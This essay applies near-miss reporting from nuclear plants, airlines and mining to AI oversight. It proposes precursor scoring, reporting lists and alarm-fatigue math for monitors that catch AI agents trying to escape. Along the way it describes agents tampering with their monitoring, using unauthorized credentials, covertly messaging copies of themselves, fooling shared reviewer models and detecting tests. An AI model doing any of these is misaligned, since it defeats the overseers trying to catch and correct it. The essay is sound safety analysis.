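Two events at the Waterford plant in Louisiana that year show how the method differs from ordinary judgment. In March a transformer caught fire and the reactor shut down automatically. The staff put the chance of core damage at six in a million. This was below Waterford's threshold for such events, which is higher than one in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor. In October a backup generator failed during a routine test. There was no emergency, but the generator might not have worked if the plant had needed it in the previous three months. The NRC provisionally counted that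 failure as a precursor.

The program also shows that counting precursors is not enough to measure risk. It identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since it began, but two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The total risk showed no clear trend over the decade. Meanwhile, backup generator failures had become more common, with 16 in three years, equal to the highest number in the program's history.

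These probabilities depend on the NRC's models of each plant, which can't include a chain of failures that nobody has thought of. There has also been no US meltdown since Three Mile Island to check the estimates against. But even a rough estimate is better than assuming that every event that did no harm had no chance of causing it.

### What airlines learn from and what they miss

Some of the most useful evidence about near misses exists only in the memory of the person who made the mistake. In a review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*, Downer (2017) gives the example of an air traffic controller who almost confuses two flights, and who may barely avoid a catastrophe without leaving any trace of it. Macrae studied safety investigators at five large airlines and two agencies in Britain and Australia. These investigators depend on rules that make it easier for staff to report their own errors.

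Confidential reporting is one such rule. In the United States, pilots and controllers can send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally does not penalize people who promptly report an unintended violation, so a pilot who lands safely after a mistake has a reason to report it.

Collecting reports doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from them. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They compared each airline with its own record at other times, so that lasting differences between airlines would not distort the result. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that looked benign.

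The obvious near misses included fires on board and ice on the wings, both of which had led to accidents before. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines overlooked others, such as aircraft rolling along the runway when they should be stationary, faults in cockpit displays, crew members becoming unable to work, and false alarms.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that airlines are missing a chance to get safer. But benign-looking events may have little to do with accidents, in which case studying them carefully would not reduce accidents. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that airlines with more of these events later had more accidents, as Yorio and Moore did for mines.

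The finding is still discouraging for other industries, because airlines probably take near misses more seriously than anyone else. If even airlines react mainly to events that look dangerous, an AI company is unlikely to do better without a deliberate effort. It might overlook a model that quietly exchanges messages with another copy of itself, because that looks much less alarming than a model attacking a hospital.

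In *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), Madsen advises looking at events that the industry once considered unacceptable but that now happen so often they seem normal. For an AI developer, these would be behaviors that stopped a test two years ago but are now only logged.

### When there are too many alarms

A company can't investigate every error. In The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety*, Madsen cites research in which crews made at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. At that rate, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would have such errors on about 680 of them. If it treated every one as an emergency, its staff would soon stop taking emergencies seriously.

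Alarm fatigue is a form of habituation in which people respond less to alarms because so many have been false. It can make a more sensitive alarm worse than a less sensitive one, even before anyone gets tired.

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 AI agents a day, and ten of them try to escape. A monitor catches 99% of the attempts but raises a false alarm for 1% of the other agents. It produces about 1,010 alerts a day, of which about ten are real. If the staff have time to investigate only 100 alerts, chosen at random, they will find about one escape attempt.

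A less sensitive monitor flags 80% of the attempts and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It produces about 108 alerts, of which eight are real. The same staff can investigate nearly all of them and will find about seven of the attempts. That is seven times as many as they would find with the first monitor, even though the first monitor flags almost every attempt.

Staff habits would probably widen the gap. With the sensitive monitor, 99 in 100 alerts are false, so someone who closes every alert without reading it will be right 99% of the time. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm would help only if staff had time to check. Otherwise they would stop work all day or find quick reasons to call alerts false.

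An unnecessary pause may waste a few hours of computing, though, while a missed escape could do great harm. That is a reason to hire more people to investigate alerts, or to have a second system sort them, before making the monitor less sensitive. The developer could also adjust the monitor for different work, since an agent that summarizes documents in a sealed environment needs less attention than one that is learning to attack networks.

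Madsen and colleagues counted false alarms as a kind of near miss. This makes sense because a pilot who has learned to ignore a warning light may ignore it when the danger is real. An organization can try to avoid alarm fatigue by counting its false alarms and treating a rise in them as a fault to repair.

### What AI would need

The simplest reporting rule to copy comes from mining, where operators must report a roof fall even if it hurts nobody, because the law lists roof falls as reportable events. The main AI laws in the United States mostly require reports only after somebody is hurt. A similar list for AI could include an agent reaching the internet without permission, using credentials that nobody gave it, or tampering with its own monitoring. Developers would also have to report how many agents they ran, since ten such events among 1,000 agents would be far worse than ten among a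 billion.

Somebody would then have to judge how close each event came to disaster. A developer could try to copy the NRC's calculation by listing the safeguards between an agent and serious harm, and multiplying the chances that those still working would fail. If three safeguards remained and each had a 10% chance of failing, the estimated chance of serious harm would be one in 1,000.

This number would probably be too low. An agent that has got past one barrier may go on looking for a way past the next, whereas a broken generator doesn't try to disable the other generator. The safeguards may also share a weakness. If one AI model reviews the agent's actions and another copy of it reviews the alerts, the same trick might fool both. There is also no agreed account of how an AI catastrophe would unfold, whereas engineers know in detail how a reactor core overheats.

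A cruder scale could still be useful. It could score an event higher for each safeguard that failed, and highest if only luck or the agent's own choices prevented harm. Oil companies use tiers to separate dangerous events from trivial ones without estimating a probability for each. To score the alert of 27 June 2026 on such a scale, OpenAI's staff would have had to ask which barriers the agents had already crossed, and not only whether the activity came from an authorized test.

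Developers should not be the only ones scoring, because a low score would let them continue working. The reports also need to go to an agency that companies don't fear. Offshore drilling has such an arrangement. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which does not regulate drilling, lists its reports on well equipment failures in *Precursor Safety Data Publications*. For AI, the drawback is that the public might learn less about which company was responsible.

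The NRC's practice of explaining its dismissals would be easy to adopt. It published its reason for dismissing each event that it analyzed and rejected in 2024. At the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, for example, an operator closed the wrong valve while the backup system was out of service, and reopened it four minutes later. The staff judged the risk very low, but anyone who later notices a pattern of wrong valves can find the event and reconsider it. When an AI company closes an alert as "part of the test", it should keep a similar record.

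The last requirement has no close equivalent at a nuclear plant, which runs the same reactor for decades. Whenever a developer replaces a model, it has to work out how much of the old record still applies. It could test the new model on the tasks that led to earlier incidents, as OpenAI did with some of its hardest hacking tasks before it released Astra. If the new model behaves better, the developer has some reason for confidence, though less if the model could detect that it was being tested. If nobody makes the comparison, it is safer to assume that the count of harmless faults starts again from zero.
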